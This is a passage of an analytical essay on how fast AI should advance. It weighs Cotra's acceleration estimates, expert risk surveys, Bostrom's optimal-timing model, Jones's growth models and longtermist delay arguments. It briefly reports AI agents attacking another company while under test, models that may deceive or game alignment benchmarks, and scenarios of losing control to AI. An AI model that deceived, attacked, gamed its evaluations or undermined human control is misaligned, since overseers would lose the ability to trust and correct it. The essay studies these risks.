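Cotra notes that AI capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods. If each used to supply half the growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need compute. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so with a fixed amount of compute for experiments, output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling output then takes nine times the labour. Her range is about four to nine times,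 but she raises her estimate to roughly ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Her result also depends heavily on weighting labour and compute equally. If labour counted for 70% and compute for 30%, less than five times the labour would be enough.

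The greater worry is that the gains compound. If AI progress starts at twice its old pace and the pace doubles again after each old year's worth of progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks. Three years of progress would then fit into ten and a half months. Cotra extrapolates that AI would reach superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive.

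Something could well interrupt this acceleration. Experiments might run short of compute, or good ideas might become too hard to find. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Slowing down would help most before AI can do so, and would have to cover research inside the companies as well as public releases.

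Outside reviews already lag behind the models. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's July models on 20 October and 5 November, and by then it had released a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. If capabilities grow twice as fast, a three-month review will fall as far behind as a six-month review does now.

Lawmaking is even slower. Chris Painter testified for METR at a US Senate hearing ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), and a hearing is only an early step towards a law.

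Slower progress would give evaluators and legislators time to catch up, but that time would help only a little unless they also had better tests on which to base requirements. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. AI companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks.

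**Competition.** A company that spends three months on extra tests may lose customers to one that does not. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute over whether competition has already weakened precautions. Nathan Calvin, who criticises AI companies' conduct on safety, objects that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replies that the company needed the flexibility and can do far more to raise industry standards if it is at the frontier. He also lists costly precautions that Anthropic has taken, such as delaying the release of Mythos.

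Amodei's list shows that competition has not removed every precaution. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning after the incidents to improve safety. Still, a promise offers little protection if a company drops it when keeping it becomes expensive. Slower progress would relieve the pressure if all the leading developers were under the same limit, because none would gain much by skipping a test. A developer that slowed down alone would be under more pressure than before.

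### Gradual disempowerment at a slower pace

The case for slowing down is weaker when the risk is gradual disempowerment. A year of research might reveal why a model deceives people, but it would not make a government care about citizens it no longer needs. If AI eventually does nearly all useful work, slowing down may only delay people's loss of influence, say from 2035 to 2045. Halting the development of more advanced models would also not stop companies from replacing workers with existing ones.

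The extra years could still be valuable, because people would keep their bargaining power during them. Workers who can strike, and whose taxes pay for the government, are in a good position to demand a share of AI companies' profits or a rule that humans must make certain decisions. Once AI has replaced them, they would have to rely on goodwill. A thirty-year transition gives them several elections to notice what is happening and respond, while a five-year transition may give them only one.

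Slower progress helps only if people use the extra time, and they may not want to. Each step in handing decisions to AI can look attractive on its own. A hospital that lets AI allocate its beds may treat patients better, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules may save money. Meanwhile, the companies that profit from the change can lobby harder against limits. Without new rules on who owns AI and who may overrule it, slower progress probably just postpones gradual disempowerment.

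### Expert estimates of the risk

The largest survey of AI researchers took place in late 2023, well before the incidents of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading venues. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so its true probability cannot be higher. The difference must come from the wording or from which researchers happened to receive each question.

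Forecasters with good records are less worried than AI specialists. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament in which the forecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the specialists. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but their estimates barely converged.

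Individual researchers differ far more. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The Forbes Australia report of his remarks includes no number. In 2023 he had put the chance of an eventual AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Either figure could fairly be quoted as his "probability of doom". Irving's figure of about 50% is for everyone dying. At the other end, Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid strike to cause human extinction.

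Experts have no past cases to count and no well-tested theory from which to derive these numbers, so they combine their impressions of several uncertain steps. Many of them have not studied the question closely. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those who have studied the question most may have done so because they were already worried.

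Even much easier forecasts have gone wrong. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was far higher. Greenblatt knows the subject unusually well, and he was forecasting less than a year ahead, about something people can at least partly measure.

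Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, conclude that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. They are right that a government should not restrict an industry because someone estimated the risk at 20% rather than 2%. But a government that doesn't estimate the risk still has to decide how fast AI may advance. If it lets development run at full speed, it is acting as if the risk were small or waiting would not reduce it.

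## How long to wait if only people alive today count

A government that has estimated the risk still has to decide how long to wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make human extinction through AI a subject of academic study, works out how long in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who already exist, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting and that the best delay is usually less than ten years.

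### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of a fatal attack each day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthier years. Waiting a little may also make sense if a better surgeon is on the way. Bostrom thinks Russian roulette, which people who fear AI sometimes use as a comparison, is misleading because someone who refuses to play stays safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence go on dying, at a rate of about 170,000 a day.

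Bostrom's first calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, compared with 40 otherwise. Launching therefore gives more expected years as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

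The cut-off depends little on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom told a reader that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, and 700 years would still give a cut-off of 94%. The cut-off depends much more on the assumption that AI would cure ageing. If success added only 20 years to the 40, it would fall to 33%.

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where he told another reader that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation only compares launching now with never launching. Most people who want a delay want to use it to make AI safer, so they are choosing between launch dates.

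### The timing rule

That choice involves a tradeoff between state risk and step risk. For the heart patient, the state risk is the chance of dying while waiting for surgery, and the step risk is the chance of dying during it. For people alive today, the state risk is the chance of dying from ordinary causes before advanced AI is launched, and the step risk is the chance that the launch is catastrophic.

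Let m0 be a person's yearly chance of death before the launch, m1 the yearly chance after a successful one, and p(t) the chance that a launch at time t kills everyone. If the death rates are constant, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t)) / m1

The first part is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m1 years that follow. Differentiating E(t) shows that waiting pays as long as

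yearly fall in p > m0 × (1 − p) − m1

The left side is the gain from another year of safety work. The right side is the chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The final m1 is a small correction for the year of life gained by waiting, which is worth 1/1,400 of the prize.

Bostrom credits Binder's 2021 model with weighing state risk against step risk in this way. In that model, the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional improvement in safety equals the background risk. Bostrom's rule gives the same condition if m1 is small enough to ignore.

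Suppose that p starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, with m0 at 1/40, or 2.5%. In the first year, waiting lowers p by about five percentage points and loses about 1.2, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. After nine years, p is about 19%, and another year of waiting gains about two points and loses about two. The gain and loss are equal after 9.4 years. At constant death rates, about a fifth of today's population would have died by then, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing everyone else. Even so, a person's expected remaining life is about 910 years with this wait, compared with 700 with an immediate launch.

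The best wait changes greatly with the starting risk and the speed of safety progress, as these figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
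| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait in the table comes when the risk falls at a moderate rate. If it hardly falls, people die during the wait for very little added safety, and if it falls fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom tries a range of speeds without estimating which is right, so a government could use his table to decide how long to wait only if it already knew how much waiting would reduce the risk.

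### Which death rate to use

Bostrom uses a constant yearly death rate of 2.5%, or 1/40, because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, which is about right. But the real death rate is 0.75%, so his rate would mean 200 million deaths next year instead of about 60 million. A constant rate of 0.75% would give an average of 133 more years, which is far too many. No constant rate matches both the number of deaths next year and the average years of life left, because the chance of dying rises steeply with age.

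1/40 is the better figure for the choice between now and never, since that choice compares whole lifetimes. The loss from waiting one more year depends on how many people die in that year, so the current death rate is better for a short wait. If m0 is 0.75% and everything else in the example stays the same, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%.

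But a death rate of 0.75% is too low for a wait that long, because the analysis counts only people alive today, and in twenty years they will all be twenty years older. If their death rate starts at 0.75% and rises by just under 4% of its value each year, they live about 40 more years on average, which fits both facts. The best wait is then about 15 years, with a risk of about 10% at launch.

| Death rate before launch | Best wait | Risk at launch |
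|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, constant | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 0.75%, constant | 20 years | 6% |
| 0.75%, rising as people age | 15 years | 10% |

Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions should therefore wait more than 1.5 times as long as his table suggests, at least in this example. Even that may be too short, because using the overall death rate treats a 90-year-old's death as just as great a loss as a child's. That makes sense here only if AI would make old people young again.

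### Discounting, quality of life and the worse off

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. Some people care less about distant years than near ones, which makes centuries of extra life less attractive. In the example with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, waiting means giving up more, and the best wait falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if people also value each additional year somewhat less than the one before, because they are then less willing to gamble the years they already have.

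Bostrom takes the strength of that last effect from health economics studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. Those studies cover lives of ordinary length, so they provide little evidence about how much anyone would value a 900th year.

He concludes that such adjustments do not overturn the basic pattern. This is fair when safety improves at a reasonable speed, but much less so when it improves slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. Discounting at 3% changes this to a 29-year wait, doubling the quality of life changes it back to launching at once, and the last adjustment makes it a 4.4-year wait, so these numbers would be of little use to a government that expected slow progress.

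Many people also think policy should give extra weight to those who are worse off. Bostrom argues, without calculating the effect, that this shortens the wait, because the old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. He says people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

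One view about fairness favors a later launch. It holds that a life is more or less complete at 70, so the old gain little from an early launch, while the young could lose decades. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem to matter less in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and poor prospects, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

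### Moving fast, then pausing

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to launch, because researchers could then study the real system rather than its weaker predecessors and use it to help with safety work. In his illustrative figures, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next twelve months. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

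Suppose such a system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and the risk falls by 10% a year in the meantime. With all the complications above included, the best pause once the system exists is 1.3 years. That is just long enough to benefit from the two fastest periods, and it lowers the risk to about 15%.

Bostrom then also lets the decision-maker choose how quickly to build the system. With a starting risk of 20% and the other figures unchanged, it would be best to have the system immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years before the default date. His advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

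The length of the pause should depend on what researchers find. In another version of the model, the decision-maker does not know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests that the system may pass or fail. The decision-maker launches early after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In the scenario where the system is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a different scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk.

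The advice to hurry and then pause follows almost directly from the assumption that safety work goes fastest just before launch. It also assumes the system is harmless while people study it, because in Bostrom's model a catastrophe can happen only at launch. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026 while still being tested, and AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If a system capable enough to launch is already dangerous in the laboratory, people face some of the launch risk when the pause begins, which makes reaching that point sooner less attractive.

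Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Growth against extinction

Longer life is the main benefit in Bostrom's calculation. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with income and asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) presents two models. A revised version of the paper appeared in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

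In the first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction, a figure Jones chose for illustration. People choose when to switch the AI off and live on what they have gained. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption. That multiple rises as people get richer, so they should keep running the AI until the multiple reaches ten.

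How rich that is depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which is called the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The multiple then rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. This takes 40 years, with about a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster, with a coefficient of 2 in the standard formula. Under that assumption, people should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%.

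The difference is so large because the sharper curve has an upper limit. If average American consumption today counts as 1 and death counts as zero well-being, then well-being at consumption c is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and would stay below 7 however rich people became, so the possible gain of less than one unit does not justify a large risk of losing six.

The result also depends on the made-up risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, growth divided by risk is five, which is below today's multiple of six, so people should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility.

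Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's because it has a single risk of extinction, when people adopt AI. With the sharper curve, raising growth from 2% to 10% justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even immediate infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life don't run into the ceiling the way extra consumption does.

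Jones therefore gives Bostrom some support. Wealth alone justifies only a small risk unless utility is close to logarithmic, so the case for taking a high risk depends on the belief that AI would make lives much longer.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones also counts people born later, at a discount. If he discounts the future much less, the risk he finds acceptable in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because the longer lives of later generations then count for far more.

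Neither of Jones's models includes the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds this possibility. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

### What people want besides a longer life

Jones points out that his calculations treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is much worse. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a similar objection to Bostrom's first model, which treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people so that the rest live longer. Bostrom replied that such a plan might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same.

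Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, commented that people alive today want more than long, pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A person-affecting view can count these wishes because the people who have them already exist. Bostrom answered that concern for children does favour waiting, but that people also love their parents, who might not survive a long delay. He offered no similar counterargument to the wish that humanity should survive, which he said belonged in an analysis of existential risk that he had left for possible future work.

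It is unclear how strong that wish is. One commenter argued that it is weak, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which respondents, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another, Oliver Habryka, replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He also thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if people alive now lived happily.

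Even a fairly weak wish to help future generations could change the best launch date a lot. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rebuilt the basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their expected lifespan for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months and expect 1,120 more years. Someone willing to settle for 1,008 years could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The wait can grow this much because each extra year of delay near the best date reduces a person's expected lifespan very little.

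This objection is hard to dismiss because the commenter accepts all of Bostrom's other assumptions. The commenter's code also reproduced Bostrom's table of waiting times, apart from one apparent misprint.

### Longer life without superintelligence

Bostrom acknowledges that his argument for haste is weaker if medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when safety work has made the risk minimal, because most people could expect to be alive then. He also models a sudden fall in death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence. In the example with a capable system five years away and a starting risk of 50%, this raises the best pause from 1.3 years to about six.

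One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the speed of safety progress in detail. This is a real gap, since his main tables assume that none will happen. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also doubted that many people would choose cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, because few have done so. But he agreed that if people became safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower pace.

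Another objection is that Bostrom assumes everyone would receive the treatments. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived another 40 years as usual, people would live another 176 years on average after a successful launch. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching would still be 77%, but nine in ten people would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

The basic model also has only two outcomes, success and everyone's death. It would count a gradual loss of control over AI as a success if nobody died. One commenter feared that whoever controls the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. But Bostrom notes that misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case his reasoning would tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment.

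### Consent, and how far the argument goes

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper as a whole and calls it reckless, though he counts Bostrom among the people who most influenced his thinking about AI. He objects that Bostrom can defend himself by saying he only worked out what one moral view implies, while politicians may take the paper as advice to race ahead. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 20% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, or even 1%, for the prospect of living to 1,000.

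Häggström is less fair when he cites cases where launching immediately is best even at a 95% risk. In Bostrom's table of waiting times, that happens only if safety work never reduces the risk.

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible, complex view. This agrees with his earlier work, such as *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which gives great weight to future people. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support acceleration, and Bostrom called this plausible. Habryka thought the paper's wording was partly to blame, because its conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this depends on whose interests count.

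Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it, but he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom told Kulveit that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the choice whoever makes it. The comparison with surgery does not help with the question of who should choose, because a patient can refuse an operation, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who had said no.

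## How long to wait if future generations count

People not yet born cannot refuse a launch either, and they may be most of the people it could affect. If their interests count, the best wait is much longer than in Bostrom's person-affecting model, but it is still limited because something other than AI could destroy civilisation in the meantime.

### Delay against extinction

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. A civilisation with very advanced technology could settle other star systems and use their energy to support worthwhile lives. Until it does, that energy goes to waste. Bostrom counts about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and estimates that each could power 10⁴² computer operations a second. A human brain performs at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the supercluster could run 10³⁸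 simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer for every second.

Some readers will doubt that a simulated person counts as a person. If we count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because extinction would forfeit the whole future. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would lose only a tiny fraction of that future. He estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

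The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance that civilisation survives to settle the stars, and T the number of years it then lasts at a steady level. The expected value is p × T. One more percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × T, while a delay of d years costs p × d, so the two balance when

d = 0.01 × T / p

With T at a billion years and p close to 1, d is 10 million years. The number of stars doesn't affect the result, because a larger population makes extinction and delay worse in the same proportion. Only the length of the future matters. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, puts the lifespan of a typical species at roughly a million years. Even if humanity's future were only that long, one percentage point would still be worth 10,000 years of delay.

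But Bostrom's huge figure assumes that humanity is living through a temporary period of danger, which many philosophers call the time of perils. If civilisation instead faced a 0.1% chance of destruction every year for ever, it would last 1,000 years on average, and the percentage point would be worth only about ten years.

### Background risk

For a longtermist, the main drawback of delay is that a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other technology could destroy civilisation before safe AI arrives to help prevent it. Carlsmith puts this background risk at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. For the risk to individuals, he uses the present death rate of 0.75% a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this would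 be quite easy to achieve, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

The low end of that range, 0.1%, matters for civilisation, but it is based on a guess. Almost none of that risk is natural, since one estimate from the historical record puts natural extinction risk below one in 870,000 a year. The rest comes from human activity, and there is no long record from which to estimate it.

Carlsmith does not calculate a best wait, but we can find one by replacing the death rate in the timing rule for people alive today with the background risk to civilisation. Suppose AI risk starts at 50% and falls by the same proportion each year, and safe AI would end the background risk. The wait that gives civilisation the best chance of surviving is then as follows.

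| Background risk per year | AI risk falls 1% a year | AI risk falls 10% a year | AI risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 170 years | 38 years | 8.4 years |
| 0.5% | 41 years | 23 years | 6.1 years |
| 1% | 3 months | 17 years | 5.1 years |

In Bostrom's basic model for people alive today, the middle column gives a wait of 9.4 years. With a background risk of 0.1%, launching then gives civilisation an 81% chance of surviving, and waiting 38 years raises it to 95%. The figures in the first column are not very reliable. The 170-year figure, for instance, depends on safety research making slow but steady progress for a century and a half, and on nobody breaking the agreement to wait.

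Even a patient longtermist should eventually stop waiting. In the 38-year case, AI risk has fallen to 0.9% by the end. Waiting for it to reach 0.1% would take another 21 years, which would remove 0.8 percentage points of AI risk but add about two points of background risk. Carlsmith warns against waiting too long in this way. Some advocates of restraint want a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus before development resumes, and some talk as if restraint were worthwhile even when the risk is 1% or less, however slowly it is falling.

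The background risk may also change during the wait. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a long delay is that AI already in use could make biological weapons easier to build, and defences might not keep up. He notes that this is a reason to start any pause early, before such abilities spread. Safer AI tools might instead reduce the danger. He also thinks the years after safe superintelligence arrives could still be dangerous, in which case waiting does less harm than the table suggests.

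### When faster progress is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that concern for long-term survival should typically be a reason to speed technology up. They start with state risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe that comes with each level of technology. The total risk depends on how long civilisation spends at each level. If a dangerous stretch of development takes 100 years at 0.2% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. Doubling the speed shortens the stretch to 50 years and lowers the chance to below 10%.

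Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because any constant risk eventually proves fatal. In the paper's thought experiment, a disaster returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

Faster development helps only if it leads to a safe state, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect that it will. As in Jones's models, people value staying alive more, relative to extra consumption, as they get richer, so they give up more consumption for safety. In their model, risk first rises with technology and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Risk follows this pattern only if the coefficient for the curvature of utility is above 1. At 1 or below, catastrophe is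 certain in the long run even under the best policy.

The gain from speed is modest in their example. They assume the risk is 0.1% a year today, rises for about 25 years and then falls, which gives a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points for each year gained. A year's delay that cut AI risk by 0.1 percentage points would do slightly more good than a year gained.

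For AI the argument may fail altogether, because much of the danger is step risk, or transition risk in the authors' terms. Suppose that the yearly danger grows with the speed of development raised to some power z. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly danger by 2 to the power z but halves the time, so:

- if z is 0.5, total risk falls by 29%;
- if z is 1, as in Jones's models, speed makes no difference;
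- if z is 2, total risk doubles.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes the same condition from the paper's latest version. In that version, faster growth raises transition risk if the danger is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", which means z is above 1.

AI development probably meets that condition at its present pace. A company that releases models twice as often takes twice as many risks each year and has less time to examine each model, so the yearly danger probably more than doubles.

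Good policy could offset this. With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, faster progress does harm only if z is above 5, because society responds to it by spending more on safety. But this higher limit applies only once society has started that spending, which in the simulation is still 25 years away. It also depends on safety measures that cover many dangers at once, such as testing sewage for new diseases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that some protections have to be provided separately for every experiment. Examining AI models seems closer to that kind.

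They also give an example in which speed is disastrous because technology gets more dangerous as it advances, while protective tools improve no faster than they would have anyway. Speeding up the technology can then reduce a good chance of survival to zero. So faster AI development makes people safer only if safety work speeds up with it, or if governments respond strongly enough to compensate.

Greater wealth may not stop governments from responding badly. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that AI systems in charge may underestimate the danger of growth and take too few precautions if their values became fixed before anyone recognised that danger.

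None of this justifies stopping for good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But that rate is for technology as a whole, so their finding is compatible with slowing AI while speeding up vaccines. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the benefit of getting rich quickly in much the same way, but allows that prioritizing safer technologies for several years could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

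### Whether arriving earlier has lasting value

Economists usually treat faster progress as a lasting benefit because it makes every later generation a little better off. Ord thinks this argument leaves out humanity's eventual end. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he imagines that science, institutions, morals and everything else move ahead by a year and stay a year ahead. Whether this does any good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

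If the end has a fixed date, such as the burning out of the sun, people skip a year at today's level and get an extra year at the final level, which may be far better. The gain is

(value of a year at the end − value of a year now) × years gained

If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through a weapon that destroys everyone soon after its invention, the end also comes a year earlier, and humanity loses a year and gets nothing in return. A delay has the opposite effect in both cases, so when progress causes the end, waiting a year gives humanity one more year. Ord does not claim to know which case is more likely, but he complains that people who praise progress rarely ask which one applies.

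Ord also shows that even in the favourable case, speeding up progress is worth little compared with survival. If humanity could last a million years, reaching every later stage of progress a year sooner is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving the near future. If the value of each year instead grows with the cube of time, as it might if people spread through space in all directions, the last year is worth four average years and the figure rises to about four in a million. Both figures are far below Carlsmith's threshold of 0.1 percentage points, which is a thousand in a million. A longtermist can therefore nearly ignore the years of good life that a delay removes and consider only how the delay changes the risk.

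Ord's simple comparison leaves out the possibility that moving ahead by a year also means skipping that year's danger. If it does, moving ahead can be good even when human activity causes humanity's end. This is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mechanism, and it has the same problem if researchers would have made AI safer during the skipped year.

### What survival leaves out

Like Bostrom's basic model, these calculations count a future as a success if civilisation survives, even if a single company or dictator controls it for ever.

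In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the future deserves about as much attention as securing it. In his example, which uses numbers he says are close to his own view, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but the future after survival would be only 10% as good as the best one people could achieve. Eliminating the risk to survival would gain 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%. Raising its quality from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much as eliminating the risk.

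On these numbers, a delay's political effects could easily matter more than its effect on safety. If waiting a year lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, it gains 0.1% of the best possible value. If enforcing the wait also gives a few people so much power that the quality of the future drops from 10% to 9%, that loses about 0.8%. If governments instead use the year to agree on how to share power, and the quality rises to 11%, that gains about 0.8% on top of the 0.1% from added safety.

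A worldwide slowdown creates a serious danger of concentrated power, because somebody has to enforce it. Carlsmith doubts that a global body with something like a state's monopoly on force would be desirable, even if it greatly reduced the risk from misaligned AI. A company that slows down by itself raises this worry much less. But the winner of a race could also end up with too much power.

Such effects may not last. Ord points out that most improvements would have happened later anyway, so making them now brings only a temporary benefit. Locked-in values are an exception. If the first very powerful AI systems permanently set the values that guide society, any earlier improvement to those values could last as long as civilisation does. This is a reason to delay the lock-in, which could mean delaying AI or building AI that does not make anyone's values permanent.

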